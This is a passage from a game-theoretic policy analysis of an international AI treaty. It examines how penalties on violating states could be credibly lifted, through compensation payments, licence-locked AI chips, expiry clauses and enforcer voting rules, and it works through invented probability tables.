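The neutral country also has to stay neutral under pressure. Even Germany's central bank gave in to the United States over Iran's cash, and few countries could refuse both the United States and China.

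**Compensation.** Enforcers could owe the target an amount *F* if they keep a penalty after the inspector has certified compliance. The enforcer then lifts the penalty if *rD* + *G* < *k* + *F*. With the earlier numbers and *F* = 3, the payment cancels the enforcer's gain from excluding its rival, so the enforcer again lifts the penalty when *r* is below 0.2.

A larger payment would be dangerous because, with *F* = 7, the enforcer does better by lifting the penalty whenever *r* is below 0.6, even if it thinks the target is probably cheating. The right amount is therefore close to what the enforcer gains from the exclusion, and nobody can measure that gain well. Enforcers would also have to deposit the money when the penalty began, since a government willing to break its promise of relief may refuse to pay for breaking it. Some enforcers might then decide not to penalise violations at all.

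The draft by Scher and colleagues has one related provision. If the Council finds that a Protective Action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the dispute measures against the state responsible. The draft has no comparable provision for a state that prolongs sanctions.

**Hardware licences.** Chipmakers could build a lock into each AI chip so that it runs only with a current licence, which would be renewed each period after inspectors verified compliance. Scher and colleagues suggest locks that need approval from several parties, so that other members could disable the chips of a country that withdrew. If renewal were automatic after verified compliance, the locks would also assure a penalised country that its chips would work again once it complied. It could then get its computing power back within hours, because nobody would have to ship anything or persuade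 a bank to take it as a customer.

The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that can withstand a capable state's secret attempts to break them, and they knew of no significant progress since then. Governments would also have to give rivals the power to shut down data centres that their own economies, and perhaps their armed forces, depend on. If every party had to approve each licence, any one of them could keep a compliant state's chips off.

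Another option in the draft's notes is a pair of "killswitches" with which the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's chips. These might deter withdrawal very well, but they could not be part of a promise of relief, because the shutdown would be irreversible.

**Expiry.** A penalty could lapse unless the enforcers voted to renew it, as the draft's emergency changes to the training limits do after thirty days. Finke recommends a five-year term for the whole agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

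If a penalty expires on a set date, a violator might wait for that date while preparing its next training run. Finke warns that AI developers could do the same if they expected an agreement to lapse. An alternative without a set date is the rule China proposed for Iraq in 1999, under which a favourable report from inspectors would suspend the penalty unless the enforcers voted to keep it. The effect of either rule depends heavily on how many votes it takes to continue the penalty.

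### A vote among five enforcers

Suppose five states enforce the agreement. Once inspectors have verified compliance, each state favours relief with probability 0.8. During a violation, each favours the penalty with probability 0.9. The numbers are invented, and for now each state decides independently.

If all five states must agree to lift the penalty, relief follows compliance with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If a majority must vote to continue it, the penalty outlasts compliance only when at least three states oppose relief, which has a probability of about 6 percent. The table applies these results to the earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*)*C* > *v*, again with a penalty of 10 and a concession worth 4 to the target.

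| Rule | Relief after compliance | Penalty survives a violation | (*p* − *q*)*C* | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting needs all five votes | 33% | Over 99.9% | 3.3 | Defies |
| Continuing needs three votes | 94% | 99% | 9.3 | Complies |
| Continuing needs all five votes | Over 99.9% | 59% | 5.9 | Complies |

Requiring unanimity to lift penalties reduces a violator's chance of escaping them from about 1 percent to almost nothing, but it also removes most of a compliant state's chance of relief. Requiring unanimity to continue penalties is too lenient, since a violator would escape 41 percent of the time.

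The 1 percent chance applies to each vote. If the enforcers voted every month and each vote were independent, a violator would have about a 10 percent chance of escaping within a year. More frequent votes would bring relief sooner but would also give violators more chances to escape.

Much of the improvement comes from dropping unanimity rather than changing the default. When all five states vote, letting three votes lift the penalty also gives relief 94 percent of the time. The default starts to matter when states abstain. If two of the five always abstain, a motion that needs three votes must win all the remaining states. When the motion is to lift the penalty, relief follows compliance 51 percent of the time and the left side of the inequality is 5.1. When the motion is to continue the penalty, relief follows compliance 99 percent of the time, the penalty survives a violation 73 percent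 of the time, and the left side is 7.2.

These figures suggest the two-member Council proposed by Scher and colleagues could work at first. With two independent members, consensus would deliver relief 64 percent of the time, and the left side would be 6.3. But Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states may join the Council, and each new member with a veto makes relief less likely. The majority rule in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft does not have this problem.

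### When the enforcers vote together

States seldom vote independently, because allies consult one another, several governments may rely on the same intelligence report, and a crisis can turn all of them against the target at once. The next table gives the left side of the inequality under different voting patterns. In the last row, three allies benefit from the target's exclusion, so after verified compliance they favour relief with a probability of only 0.3.

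| Voting pattern | Lifting needs all five votes | Continuing needs three votes | Continuing needs four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five independent | 3.3 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Three vote as a bloc | 5.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| All five vote as one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Three vote as a bloc and gain from exclusion | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

When the five states always vote the same way, the voting rule makes no difference. Linked votes therefore help the target under unanimity, because it has fewer separate states to persuade, but they reduce the advantage of a majority rule.

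The case in the last row is more serious. A bloc of three that profits from the exclusion can continue the penalty by itself under the three-vote rule. The target defies because it expects the bloc to do this. Even if the bloc were certain to support the penalty during a violation, the left side would rise only to 3.

Requiring a fourth vote helps because the bloc must then persuade at least one state outside it. The requirement has very little downside when the states are independent. With a self-interested bloc, it raises the left side from 2.0 to 6.4, which is enough for the target to comply.

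The same rule fails if two of the five members are loyal friends of the target. They would always vote for relief, so the other three could never reach the four votes needed to keep the penalty, and a violator would always escape. Under the three-vote rule, the other three could still keep the penalty if they all agreed. The four-vote rule is therefore best for a panel that includes at least two states with no strong tie to either side. Such states are hard to find in a dispute between the United States and China, and governments would have to choose them before anyone had accused a member of a violation.
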